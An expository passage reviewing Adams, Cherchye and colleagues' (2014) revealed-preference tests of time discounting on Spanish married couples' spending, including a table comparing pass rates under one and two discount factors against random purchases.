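Couples' purchases provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Consume Now or Later?*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) used a Spanish survey from 1985 to 1997 that recorded the spending of 2,083 married couples over four consecutive quarters. For each couple, they tested whether its purchases were the best it could afford at the prices it faced, given some felicity function and some constant discount factor within a plausible range. They then repeated the test with a separate felicity function and discount factor for each spouse.

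Only 14% of couples passed as a single decision maker with one discount factor, whereas 97.2% passed with two. The second test is easier, so Adams and colleagues also calculated how often random purchases would pass each test and subtracted this from the actual pass rate:

| Model of the couple | Couples who pass | Random purchases that pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discount factor | 14.0% | 15.1% | −1.1 points |
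| Two discount factors | 97.2% | 40.6% | 56.6 points |
| One discount factor, with bargaining power that can change every quarter | 98.4% | 98.7% | −0.3 points |

The model with one discount factor does no better than chance. Letting bargaining power change does not help, because the model can then fit almost any set of purchases. Allowing for errors in the recorded prices or quantities also makes little difference. When each spouse has a separate discount factor, about three-quarters of the couples whose purchases fit the model need a gap of no more than 0.02 per quarter between the two factors, for example 0.98 and 1. These are the smallest gaps that fit, so the real differences could be larger. The data also don't show which spouse was more patient.

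Adams and colleagues call the couples who fail the first test time inconsistent, but they follow Jackson and Yariv in using the term for a failure of stationarity. Their model with two discount factors assumes that a couple makes one efficient plan for the year and carries it out. The results therefore suggest that couples' joint preferences are not stationary. They do not show that couples break their plans, and they fit full commitment very well, at least over a year.

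The evidence that the spouses themselves discount exponentially is weaker. Adams and colleagues applied the first test to 189 people who lived alone, who beat random purchases by 14 points, more than couples did. But if the test was as demanding for them as for couples, only about 30% passed, so constant discounting fails for most single people too, even though they have no partner to disagree with. The model's success with couples probably comes partly from its flexibility, since the survey did not record which spouse consumed what, and the model can divide private goods between them in whatever way fits best. The test also assumes that people foresee prices and can borrow freely, so a single person who was short of cash for one quarter could fail it without being inconsistent.
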